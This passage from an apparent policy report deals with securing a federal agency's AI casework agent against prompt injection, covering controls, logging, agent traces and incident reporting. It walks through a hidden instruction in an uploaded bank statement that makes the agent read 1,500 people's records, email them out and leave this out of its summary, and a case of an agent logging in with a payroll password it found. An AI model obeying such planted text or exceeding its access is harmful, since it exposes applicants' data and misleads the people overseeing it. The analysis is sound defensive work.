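OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, a free and voluntary resource, maps 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, so agencies don't have to do all the matching themselves.

### The three-property rule

One rule for deciding which safeguards matter most is that no single session should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Podala Narasimha credits the software developer Simon Willison with popularizing this rule and Meta with formalizing it as the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent any two of the three properties. Meta's version is broader because the second property also includes privileged actions and the third also includes making changes. If a task needs all three, a person should approve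 what the agent does.

The hidden-instruction attack needs all three properties, because the attacker's words have to reach the model and the agent has to be able to read sensitive records and send them out. The casework agent as first designed breaks the rule every time it opens a case, because it reads uploads, searches the database and writes emails in the same session.

Removing the untrusted input would defeat the agent's purpose, which is to read what applicants send. The agency could instead split the work between two sessions. The first would read the uploads without access to the database or email, and pass on only fixed fields such as document type, date and monthly income. The second would combine these fields with the database record. An order hidden in a bank statement can't fit into a field that accepts only a number, but it could reach the second session through a free-text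 summary.

The split has drawbacks. Fixed fields leave out most of what a doctor's letter contains, and Michael and Roesner note that systems that separate privileges this way are hard to keep flexible. The second session would also still contain untrusted input, because applicants typed some of the text in the database.

The best property to remove from this agent is outside communication. The agency can do this by restricting the agent's emails to form letters and its summaries to plain text, and the agent can still read files and records. The model vendor still receives everything the agent reads, so the agency has to trust the vendor or run the model itself.

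The rule covers theft and unauthorized changes, so following it won't make an agent's work accurate. An agent that can't communicate externally can still give a caseworker a misleading summary.

### Why a filter is weak alone

A filter that stops 95 percent of attacks sounds effective. But suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is

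1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 percent. With a filter that stops 99 percent, the chance is still 63 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.95 percent of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. If one file fails, copies of it will probably fail too, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests. Some systems make this learning easy. IBM's testers found that the bug-fixing assistant gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practice on a private project before attacking a real target.

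Getting past the filter is also only the first step, because the model still has to follow the instruction. In the agency's tests, 0.5 percent of malicious files hijacked the agent. If the filter and the model failed independently, the chance of at least one hijack in 200 attempts would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.049

The filter is worth having because it makes theft less frequent, but it doesn't reduce how much is stolen each time. An attacker who found wording that got past both the filter and the model could use it repeatedly.

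| Safeguard added | Expected loss from 200 files | Loss if every attack works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 records | Up to 400,000 records |
| Filter that stops 95 percent | 100 records | Up to 400,000 records |
| Access to the open case only | 1.5 records | About 300 records |
| Form-letter emails and plain-text summaries | Almost none | Almost none |

The last row doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes. Even if all 200 files passed the filter and the model obeyed every one, the agent would have no means of sending the records. The agency would still have to make sure it had found every way the agent could send data out, so it would be wise to narrow the agent's access as well.

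A filter also needs maintenance, whereas a fixed form letter rarely does. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### What each control costs

Controls can make an agent less useful, and if an agency ignores this, its staff may work around the controls. Neither Podala Narasimha nor Michael and Roesner measured how much each control reduces usefulness, so an agency would have to find out in a trial.

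The figures below are invented to show how the count might work. They assume the casework agent handles 1,000 cases a day, with 3,000 uploaded files, 10,000 tool calls and 300 emails. If it saves caseworkers ten minutes per case, it saves them about 167 hours a day.

| Safeguard | Extra work each day | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | None after setup | 0 |
| Access to the open case only | Look up 50 related cases by hand, 3 minutes each | 2.5 |
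| Checks on tool calls | Sort out 20 wrongly blocked calls, 3 minutes each | 1 |
| Form-letter emails only | Write 15 unusual requests, 4 minutes each | 1 |
| No email tool at all | Send all 300 emails by hand, 2 minutes each | 10 |
| Approval of every email | Check 300 emails, 30 seconds each | 2.5 |
| Approval of every tool call | Check 10,000 calls, 10 seconds each | 28 |
| Input filter | Read 30 wrongly blocked files, 4 minutes each | 2 |
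| 15-minute delay on emails | None, but applicants wait longer | 0 |

On these figures, the separate identity, open-case access, tool-call checks, form letters and filter would together take 6.5 hours of staff time a day, or about 4 percent of the time the agent saves. Approving every tool call would take more than four times as long. It would probably also protect less, because few people could study 10,000 requests a day at ten seconds each.

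These controls take staff time and can also burden applicants. Some applicants have a relative or lawyer who handles their letters, and a form letter sent to the address on file might never reach that person. A filter might block more files in Spanish than in English if its developers tested it mostly on English ones. The agency should check whom a control burdens before deciding that the burden is small.

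### NIST's overlays for AI agents

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project could eventually do much of this selection for agencies. The overlays will be voluntary, and organizations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, according to the project's question-and-answer page.

Two of NIST's five proposed use cases concern agents, one for agents that work alone and the other for groups of agents that coordinate. The casework agent would fall under the first, unless another office connected its own agent. The original concept paper from August 2025 had a milder example, an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows, according to ExecutiveGov.

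NIST plans to publish its agent overlays last in a series that it expects to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. Its January 2026 plan puts both agent use cases in a single report, NISTIR 8605D. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for one use case in late 2025, but the plan moved the first drafts, a general introduction and the overlay for predictive AI, to between April and June. Neither draft was on the project page on October 20, when NIST renamed the project COSIS.

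The January outline gives some idea of what the agent overlay might contain. NIST assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, then adds guidance and extra controls. The extra controls include SA-11(2), on threat modelling by developers, and SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration. Neither is in the moderate baseline, but an agency could add both now.

NIST would have to rewrite much of the accompanying advice to cover agents. The outline's guidance on exfiltration is about attackers who extract a model or its training data, and doesn't mention an agent emailing someone's records. Another entry suggests checking incoming data for system commands, which would often miss an instruction in plain English. NIST has acknowledged that there may be gaps and asked reviewers whether it should add controls that aren't in SP 800-53.

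NIST plans to build the overlays by matching its taxonomy of AI attacks to controls in the catalogue, and it is also revising the taxonomy. On November 9 it released a draft new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until December 18. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and has a separate index of those attacks. The draft is a better starting point for an agent overlay than the 2025 edition, which the project page still cites.

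Even if OMB made an overlay compulsory, an agency would still have to adapt it. For example, if the casework agent were part of a high-impact system, an overlay that assumed the moderate baseline would leave out controls the system needs.

### What the record should contain

SP 800-53B requires an agency to account for every control in its baseline and to record in its security and privacy plans the reasons for any change. NIST doesn't prescribe a form for compensating controls. The form below is a new proposal that would expand the "controls" field of the exposure record. The sample entry is for the query checker.

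| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control replaced | AC-6, least privilege, inside the case database |
| Why the agency can't use it | The database gives an account every record or none |
| Replacement | A program rejects queries about any case except the open one; the agent has no other route to the database |
| Source | AC-3, access enforcement, in the SP 800-53 catalogue |
| Why protection is comparable | Even if the model obeys an attacker, it can read only the open case |
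| Test evidence | On December 3, 2026, testers sent 400 forbidden queries, covering every query type; the checker rejected all of them |
| What would break it | A new query type, a direct login to the database, or an error about which case is open |
| Cost | About 2.5 staff hours a day |
| Residual risk | An attacker could still reach the records of other people in the open case |
| End date | When the new database opens, and no later than December 1, 2027 |
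| Accepted by | The authorizing official, with name, signature and date |

For a safeguard that adds to the baseline, such as the input filter, the agency would write "none" in the first field and name the attack category instead, but would still fill in the other fields. Otherwise the safeguards against prompt injection would have the weakest documentation, because no baseline control matches them.

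The kind of evidence should depend on the kind of control. To test the query checker, staff can replace the model with a short script that sends forbidden queries directly. This shows what would happen if an attacker controlled the agent completely, and the result stays valid when the vendor updates the model. Testers can also cover every type of query, because the number of types is limited.

Nobody can try every wording of an attack on a filter, so its test results are only estimates. If none of 600 malicious files got through, the true rate for similar files could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, and new attacks could get through more often. The record should describe who wrote the test files, whether they knew how the filter worked and when they last tried something new. Staff should also run the whole attack from upload to email, since controls that each pass their own tests can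 still leave a gap between them.

The description of residual risk should be specific enough for someone to disagree with. The official learns very little from "low". It would be more useful to write that a successful attack could reveal the records of about one or two other people in the attacker's own case, and that one of them might be hiding from the attacker. The official could then ask staff to block the agent from seeing addresses in cases with a record of domestic violence.

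Only the authorizing official should accept this risk. The head of casework wants the agent to launch and may be under pressure to clear a backlog, and the vendor has a product to sell. Both can supply facts for the record, but neither should sign for the risk to applicants. If the official moves to another job, the successor should review and sign the entry so that the agency always has a current official who has accepted the risk.

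## Minimum logging for agents

An authorizing official who accepts an agent's residual risk accepts that some attacks may succeed. After a successful attack, staff would need the right logs to find out what the agent had read, what it had done and whose records it had exposed. Binding federal rules already require agencies to log activity on their systems, but OMB did not write them with agents in mind.

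### What M-26-14 requires

The current logging rules are in OMB memorandum M-26-14 of May 22, 2026. They bind executive agencies but don't cover national security systems or certain Defense and intelligence systems. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) defines event logging as "the timely and consistent recording of significant activities" in an information system.

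Agencies must give priority to two aims. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means watching network activity in real time, flagging anything unusual and responding promptly. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, in which staff trace what an attacker did after a known or suspected compromise and repair the damage. Both apply to every system that an agency operates or that a third party operates for it. After a known or suspected compromise, the agency must also give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows.

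M-26-14 replaced OMB's more prescriptive *M-21-31* (2021), which rated agencies in tiers by which logging requirements they met. According to the software company Splunk, M-26-14 dropped a strict 30-month retention rule and an exhaustive list of log types. Vought writes that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved unworkable or too expensive for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) notes that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top tier.

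Appendix B of the new memo instead lists eleven activities that an agency's logs must support. The examples in the table are for the fictional benefits agency.

| | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Determine which identity performed an operation | The service account that ran a query |
| b | Determine source and destination network addresses | The agent's host connecting to the mail server |
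| c | Identify items that someone accessed, changed or destroyed | The applicants' records that the account opened |
| d | Identify actions that change privilege levels | An administrator widening the account's access |
| e | Identify changes to infrastructure | A new server for text extraction |
| f | Monitor suspicious activity that security tools identify | A virus in an uploaded file |
| g | Look for known signs of compromise | Contact with a known attacker's server |
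| h | Look for anomalous system or user activity | A sudden burst of queries |
| i | Determine how much data an incident affected, and of what types | 1,500 people's bank details |
| j | Determine the attacker's route in and between systems | A stolen password |
| k | Generate automated alerts for all of the above | A warning about the burst of queries |

Logs must be searchable for six months, meaning staff can run detection tools on them without preparation. They must be retrievable for a year, though the agency may first need to move them out of an archive. Logs must also have accurate timestamps and be readily accessible to the agency's top-level security operations center.

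Most of the deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to carrying out the memo. Agencies therefore had to submit their logging plans by November 18, and *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives the same date. CISA provided a template for the plans. Agencies must then bring their systems up through three maturity levels, and a fourth level has no deadline.

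| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due | December 18, 2026 | February 16, 2027 | July 6, 2027 | None |
| Hardware and software in a central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of that inventory with searchable, retrievable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Baseline requirements that alerts cover | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Retrievable for | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
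| Searchable for | No minimum | No minimum | 3 months | 6 months |
| Protection of stored logs | None specified | Encryption | Encryption, including in transit, and regular hashing | Also temporary access rights and two approvals for disposal |

A system's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any measure.

The memo's retention rules conflict, because Appendix B requires six months of searchable logs and Level 3 requires only three. Barmettler (2026) warns in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that an agency could report Level 3 on time and still break the six-month rule, and advises designing for six months. Barmettler's employer, Swish, sells assessments of compliance with the memo, but the advice follows from the memo's text, because Appendix B sets a minimum for all retained logs and the maturity levels measure progress.

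Level 3 also allows up to 10 percent of a system's inventory to lack usable logs, and the casework agent could be in that 10 percent despite its wide access. M-26-14 does not specify whether an agent counts as a separate software asset or as part of the server it runs on.

### Whether the rules reach inside an agent

M-26-14's entry on artificial intelligence concerns the use of AI to analyze logs. None of the eleven activities mentions prompts, the documents a model reads, tool calls or model versions.

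Agencies probably still have a duty to log these things, because the activities describe results rather than types of log. Under activity j, for example, logs must help staff determine how an attacker got in. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets in through text that the agent reads, so an agency that doesn't save that text can't determine this. But the duty is inferred, and two agencies could reasonably reach different conclusions about what to save.

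According to Barmettler, the Logging Reference Architecture advises agencies to log user prompts, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), model outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (its origin and version). The logs should have enough context to distinguish normal behavior from prompt manipulation.

It is less clear how far this advice binds agencies. M-26-14 requires them to "adhere to the reference architecture", so these items are the closest thing in federal rules to a compulsory logging duty for agents. But the same memo describes the architecture as guidance, and Barmettler calls it a "decision framework" and says agencies "should" log the AI items. An agency that logged most of the items and gave reasons for omitting the rest could probably show that it had adhered, but one that logged none would struggle to do so.

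Barmettler's list has no separate items for retrieved documents, permission checks or human approvals. Agencies might count retrieved documents as part of the prompt, since the model receives everything as one text. But an agency that took "user prompt" to mean only what the caseworker typed would not save the attacker's words in a retrieved document.

CISA could clarify this without a new memorandum, since it must reconsider the architecture at least once a year. After any update, agencies have 30 days to revise their logging plans and 120 days to reach Level 3.

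### A minimum agent trace

An agent trace is the linked record of one agent run, covering inputs, retrieved content, tool calls, permissions, approvals and outputs. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, treats prompt injection as something to reconstruct as well as prevent. After an attack, an organization may need to show which outside content the agent accessed, what instructions it contained, which agent processed it, what checks applied and what happened next.

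The minimum trace below is a new proposal that would let an agency answer those questions. The last column shows where each field already appears, in M-26-14 or in the Logging Reference Architecture (LRA) as Barmettler describes it.

| Field | What the agency saves | Question it answers | Already in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and step | A number for the run, and one for each step | Which events belong together? | Neither |
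| Time | A synchronized timestamp for each step | What happened first? | M-26-14 |
| Identity | The agent, its account and the employee it is working for | On whose authority did it act? | M-26-14, in part |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and filters | What exactly was running? | LRA, in part |
| Request | What the employee or another program asked for | What was the agent supposed to do? | LRA |
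| Retrieved content | The text the model received, and its source | Who could have influenced the agent? | Neither |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the full contents of the call | What did the agent try to do? | LRA |
| Tool result | Record numbers, fields returned and any errors | Whose data did it reach? | M-26-14, in part |
| Permission check | The rule that applied, and whether it allowed the call | Did the controls work? | Neither |
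| Approval | Who decided, what they saw and how long they took | Did a person knowingly allow it? | Neither |
| Memory | Anything the agent saved or recalled between runs | Could the attack continue later? | Neither |
| Output | Everything the agent sent or displayed, and to whom | What left the system? | LRA |

The run number is the most useful field. All the casework agent's runs use the same service account, so their entries are mixed together in the database log. If the surrounding program attached the run number to every query and email, staff could match entries in the database and mail logs to the run that produced them. An agency could do this even if it wasn't ready to save anything else.

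For retrieved content, the agency should save the text as the model received it and keep a link to the original file. The two can differ when a file contains hidden text.

Database results need less detail. Record numbers and field names are enough to show whose income the agent looked up, so the trace doesn't need the income itself. Free-text fields are an exception because they could contain a hidden instruction.

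The trace should also include calls a control blocked and requests a reviewer refused. Brömme lists rejected approvals among the events an organization should always capture. At the benefits agency, a series of blocked queries might be the only sign that someone was practicing an attack.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, advice for chief information security officers, recommends recording many of the same things, including the model version and filter settings. It also suggests recording the model's reasoning. The reasoning is worth saving if the vendor provides it, but the proposed minimum leaves it out because many vendors show customers only a summary, or none of it.

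Agencies may have to turn on this kind of logging themselves. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* has customers enable logs of prompts, model responses and tool use separately for each product. It recommends keeping the logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, but even 180 days is slightly less than the six months M-26-14 requires.

### One leak, two sets of records

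Suppose the benefits agency had launched the casework agent as first designed, and an applicant had uploaded a bank statement containing a hidden instruction to email out other people's files. In one three-minute run, the agent made 31 database queries and sent six emails. One query retrieved the applicant's own record, and the other 30 returned 50 people's records each, so the emails contained the details of 1,500 people. Four weeks later, a bank warned the agency that thieves seemed to be using information from benefits files.

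#### From ordinary logs

In the first case, the agency meets the M-26-14 baseline but keeps no agent traces. Investigators search the mail log for unusual messages and find six large emails sent to the same outside address within a minute. The log records the sender, recipient, time and size of each email, but not its contents.

The investigators check the database log for the same few minutes. If the agent handles 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day and each run takes three minutes, about a dozen other runs overlapped with this one. The investigators can list every record the service account opened, including the 1,500 records and some others, but they can't show which of these records were in the emails.

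They also can't tell why the agent sent them. Someone might have stolen the service account's password, a caseworker might have misused the agent, or the software might have malfunctioned. An investigator who already suspected hidden text could check the 40 or so files uploaded to the cases open at the time, and might find the white paragraph. But the logs wouldn't show that the model had received it. Until the agency ruled out the other explanations, it would have to replace the password, question its caseworkers and keep the agent switched off.

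#### From the trace

With traces, investigators search for the outside address and find it in a single run. The entries for that run show the following sequence:

1. At 10:14:05, a caseworker opens the case and asks for a summary. The trace names the caseworker, the model version and the version of the standing instructions.
2. At 10:14:09, the model receives the text of the bank statement. It includes the hidden order, word for word.
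3. From 10:14:20, the agent makes 30 queries for other applicants. The permission check allows each one, and the trace lists 1,500 record numbers.
4. From 10:16:15, the agent sends six emails. The trace includes their full text and shows that nobody had to approve them.
5. At 10:16:58, the agent gives the caseworker an ordinary summary that doesn't mention the emails.

The agency now knows whom to notify and which applicant account uploaded the file. Staff can also search the past six months of traces for the same paragraph. They might find that the agent ignored it in nine earlier files from three other accounts, and learn that the attacker had been trying for weeks.

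The trace shows that the agent read the order before it ran the queries, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the order caused them. Staff could test this by running the same model version on the file with and without the order, several times each because the model's behavior varies. They couldn't run the test if the vendor had retired that version.

### Keeping the agent away from its own logs

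A hijacked agent that could edit its logs could destroy the evidence of the attack. The casework agent has no tool for editing its logs, but a coding assistant that runs commands might be able to delete files on its own machine. IBM's testers ran their own code on the computers hosting two commercial agents and could have interfered with any logs there.

The surrounding program, not the model, should write the trace and immediately send each entry to a separate store. The program's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent's credentials should give no access to the store. Ideally, the people who run the agent would not control the store. Brömme argues that evidence is weaker when the agents, the logging, the cryptographic keys and the auditors are all under the same control.

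Hashing makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and almost any change to the record produces a different code. If each entry contains the hash of the one before it, deleting an entry leaves the next one with a hash that doesn't match. An attacker who controlled the whole store could recompute every hash, so the agency should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate location. M-26-14 requires regular hashing from Level 3.

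Hashes can't show that a log is complete. If the agent found a way to query the database without going through the surrounding program, the trace would have no entry for the query and the chain would still be intact. Brömme suggests measuring coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events the trace should contain, and M is the number of those it does contain. The agency has to get N from an independent source, because events missing from the trace would otherwise be left out of both numbers. The benefits agency could use its database and mail logs. If those logs recorded 10,000 calls from the agent's account in a day and the trace contained 9,940 of them, coverage would be 99.4 percent. Staff would still need to explain the missing 60, because the attack on the benefits agency took only 37 calls.

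#### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking an agent what it did is the simplest way to find out, but the answer may not be reliable. The model generates a fluent explanation the same way it generates any other text, and it may not have access to what actually caused its behavior. If staff ask in a new session, the model may have no record of the run and could still give a plausible answer.

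An attacker can also influence the agent's account of what it did. The paragraph in the bank statement could tell the agent to leave the emails out of its summary, much as entrants in Gray Swan's competition usually had to hide their attacks. Brömme calls self-reporting by agents "useful, but insufficient", partly because the agent making the report may be the one under investigation. Investigators can use an agent's explanation as a lead and check it against the tool calls.

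Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA's reference architecture treats the output of AI that analyzes logs as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events. Agencies should keep the output linked to the original record so that someone can challenge the result.

The trace of a hijacked agent contains the attacker's instructions word for word, so an AI tool that reads the trace could be hijacked by the same text, or by other text that tells any reviewer to report that nothing is wrong. The agency should give such a tool read-only access to the traces and no way to send messages outside, and should not let it close an investigation alone.

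#### Summaries and shortened copies

Logs can also lose their value without tampering. Zorz notes CISA's warning that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks important details or consists only of summaries. A daily count of the casework agent's tool calls would have this problem.

CISA also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in an agency's log-analysis platform, since the platform may alter data as it comes in. A platform that shortens long text fields, for example, could cut off the hidden paragraph on page 14 of a bank statement. The agency should therefore store the full trace first and send the platform a copy.

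### The cost of keeping traces

Storage would probably be cheap. A hypothetical agency that handles 1,000 cases a day, each with 100 kilobytes of text, would log 25 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which would fit on a phone. Saving the entire running text at every step would waste space, since most of it repeats. With ten steps per case, the total could be up to ten times as large.

The greater drawback is that the agency creates another store of sensitive data. In a year, the traces would cover 250,000 cases. At an average of 2.5 people per case, they could hold information, including doctors' letters and bank statements, on as many as 625,000 people. Anyone who broke into the trace store could read the traces from every case, even if the agency had restricted the agent to one case at a time.

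The trace store needs at least the same FIPS 199 confidentiality rating as the data it holds, and it belongs in the agent's threat model. Section 6103 still covers IRS tax information copied into a log, and the Privacy Act will probably apply if staff look up traces by name or case number. Vought required CISA's architecture to include guidance on keeping logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully. Barmettler reports that the architecture tells agencies to apply decisions about minimizing, redacting and sharing data at one controlled point.

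However, redaction has to be selective. A filter that removes all names and addresses from the traces might also remove the attacker's email address, and one that removes uploaded text would remove the hidden instruction.

A better option is to divide the trace into an index and the contents. The index would have run numbers, times, tool names, record numbers and permission checks, and security analysts could search it freely. The text of documents and emails would be encrypted separately. Detection software could scan this text automatically, which should satisfy the six-month rule, but a person would need a recorded reason and a colleague's approval to read it. The agency would also have to log who read what.

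#### When a trace becomes a federal record

Traces may also count as federal records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from August 21, 2026, explains that whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it. Audit trails that an agency captures and uses for official business, such as investigations, are likely to be records, and the agency can dispose of them only under an Archives-approved schedule.

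The guidance does not settle whether a routine trace that nobody has opened is a record. Its five examples of common AI uses, such as drafting documents and summarizing meetings, all involve an employee using a chat assistant. But it advises agencies to treat material as a record if they need to keep it for legal or business reasons. An agency that saves traces to comply with M-26-14 has such a reason, so it would be safer to assume the traces are records from the start.

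The National Archives notes that an agency has not necessarily "received" AI material that a third-party platform passively retains, and that some products let individual users turn audit trails on or off. For a covered agent, the agency should control the audit-trail setting itself and have the vendor deliver the agent's traces to the agency's own store. Otherwise, the agency could lose both its security evidence and its official record when the contract ends.

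Keeping too few records is a risk, as is keeping too many. Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. An applicant who lost benefits after the casework agent left a fact out of a summary might need the trace to prove the omission, possibly more than a year later.

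M-26-14's one-year minimum does not override records schedules, so the benefits agency would have to agree on the retention period with its records officer before launch. It could reasonably delete the contents after a year, unless they relate to an incident, complaint or appeal, and keep the index longer. If the approved schedule for benefits case files required the agency to keep the contents longer too, it would have to protect them for that whole period.

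## Monitoring, escalation and the authority to stop an agent

A trace would help the benefits agency investigate its leak, but by then the attacker would already have 1,500 people's details. To limit the damage during an attack, someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to stop the agent. Binding federal rules set deadlines for telling CISA and Congress about incidents, but mostly let each agency decide how its staff pass on a warning.

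### From log to report

Five activities are easy to confuse, partly because one product often handles several of them.

| Activity | What it involves | Example for the casework agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Saving a record of what happened | The trace stores every database query |
| Monitoring | Examining activity during or soon after a run | A program counts queries about other cases |
| Alerting | Telling a person that something needs attention | A security analyst gets a message |
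| Escalation | Passing the event to someone with more authority, within a set time | The analyst calls the head of security operations |
| Incident reporting | Formally notifying an oversight body | The agency notifies CISA |

An organization can monitor its agents well and still fail to escalate a problem or stop an agent. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI staff noticed the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a later incident didn't know its significance. M-26-14 requires logs that can generate alerts, and M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but neither sets a deadline for an alert to reach someone who can stop an agent. Under NIST's incident reporting control, IR-6, agencies choose how quickly staff must report suspected incidents internally.

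Reporting an incident also doesn't stop it. At a 2026 NIST workshop, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, warned that people often treat incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, and so risk building mechanisms that work poorly for both.

### Federal reporting deadlines

FISMA requires civilian agencies to notify CISA of security incidents, and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since 2017, give them one hour to do so. The guidelines are binding because OMB memorandum M-25-04, *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), requires agencies to follow them. The memo also defines a "major incident". It replaced the previous year's version, and the White House list showed no successor in early July 2026, so its definitions probably still apply.

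| What the agency must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that may have compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | CISA | 1 hour after the agency's top-level security team or IT department identifies it |
| An event whose cause or nature is still unknown | CISA | Reportable after 72 hours of investigation |
| A major incident | CISA and OMB | 1 hour after the agency determines that it is major |
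| A major incident | Congress and the agency's inspector general | 7 days after the agency finds a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred |
| A major incident that is a breach of personal data | Congress, in a further report | 30 days after the agency discovers the breach |
| A breach that calls for notice to individuals | The people affected | No fixed number of days, but without unreasonable delay |

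These duties bind civilian agencies. M-25-04 does not cover national security systems.

The initial notice to CISA must describe the type of information involved, the effect on services, and the number of systems, records and users affected. The agency can give estimates and correct them later. CISA asks agencies to leave out sensitive personal information, so the benefits agency couldn't attach an agent's trace unedited. CISA replies within an hour with a tracking number and a risk rating.

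The one-hour deadline runs from when the agency's top-level team identifies the incident, so a caseworker's warning could sit in a supervisor's inbox for a week without the agency missing the deadline. The deadline for reporting a major incident similarly runs from when the agency determines that one has occurred, and Young expects that to take some time.

An incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A breach of personal data is major if misuse of the data would be likely to cause such harm. An agency must also make a major incident determination when someone accesses, takes, changes or deletes the personal data of 100,000 or more people without authorization. The casework agent as first designed could send out at most 2,000 people's records in one run,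 so an attacker would need at least 50 successful runs to reach 100,000. The agency could still judge a smaller leak to be major.

OMB memorandum M-17-12 (2017) sets separate rules for breaches of personal data. The agency's senior privacy official assesses the risk of harm to the people affected and advises the head of the agency on whether to notify them. This assessment is separate from the decision on whether to notify Congress. A leak of 1,500 people's bank details might not be a major incident, but the agency would probably still have to write to everyone affected.

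### What counts as an incident

Under FISMA, an event is an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An event is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

Neither test requires an attacker or damage that has already happened. CISA's guidelines do not mention AI agents, so applying the definition to them takes some interpretation.

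#### A blocked injection

Suppose an applicant uploads a file with hidden instructions to steal government records, and the agency's filter rejects it before the model reads it. The attempt probably doesn't meet the harm test, because nothing was in imminent danger. It could meet the rule-breaking test, since attempting the theft is probably illegal even if it fails.

However, the agency wouldn't have to report the attempt to CISA within an hour. CISA makes reporting voluntary when an agency has found that an event did not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is sensible, because agencies block too many phishing emails for anyone to read a report on each one. But the agency must first establish that there was no effect, so if the model followed the instructions and only the query checker stopped it, staff should check whether any other queries got through.

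#### An agent that exceeded its task

In the next case, the casework agent can't find an applicant's income. It finds a payroll system password in an uploaded file, logs in and looks up the figure. This is an incident under both tests, even though nobody attacked the agent, because it reached confidential data without authority and broke the agency's access rules. FISMA defines an incident by what happened, so it doesn't matter that software has no intentions.

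The answer is less clear if the agent stays within its technical permissions. Suppose it saves case summaries in a shared folder to make them easier to find later. If the folder is open to staff with no need to see the summaries, the event probably meets the harm test. If the folder isn't open to such staff, the agent may not have broken any rule, unless the agency had specified in writing where the agent could save files. Written limits on the agent's task are therefore legally useful, even though they are a weak defense against attack.

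#### Permitted records, wrong reason

The hardest case is a hidden instruction that makes the agent open 50 other applicants' records. The service account has permission to read them, so every permission check in the trace is marked "allowed", and no data leaves the agency.

This is probably still an incident. The agency gave the account wide access so that the agent could work on any case, but did not authorize it to read files for an attacker. It is probably also a breach, because M-17-12's definition includes access by an authorized user for an unauthorized purpose. That definition was presumably written for employees who look at records out of curiosity, and M-17-12 does not settle whether an agent is a "user". The applicants' privacy interests are the same either way.

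The 100,000-person rule fits this case badly. Young defines unauthorized access as gaining access "without permission", and the agent had permission. An agency could argue that the rule would not apply even if a hijacked agent read two million records, as long as it sent none out. OMB could close this gap by adding access for an unauthorized purpose to the definition.

| Case | FISMA incident? | Compulsory notice to CISA? | Breach of personal data? |
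|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that a filter blocked | Arguably | No, once the agency finds no effect | No |
| Agent used a payroll password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent read permitted records for an attacker | Probably | Probably | Probably |

CISA's form could also make it hard for CISA to count attacks on agents. Agencies have to choose from a fixed list of attack types that doesn't include prompt injection. "Impersonation" includes database injection attacks, "email" includes malicious attachments, "improper usage" covers authorized users who break the rules, and "other" covers everything else, so different agencies could file the same attack under different headings. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed a more ambitious solution, a federal database of AI incidents with mandatory disclosure.

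### The October guidance on agent incidents

Press coverage could make the voluntary October guidance on rogue agents look like two documents. On October 16, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described advice on securing test environments. Four days later, Townsend described ten practices for handling rogue agents.

Both articles are about the same document, the text by NIST, NSA and CISA that contains the ten practices. Johnson quotes it word for word, but the link in Johnson's article leads to a file named for election mail handling. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, links to the correct file on NIST's website.

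Although the practices are mainly for developers and testers, the last column below suggests how the benefits agency could use each one.

| Stage | Practice | Possible use at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit the agent to the open case |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and staff readiness | Rehearse stopping the agent |
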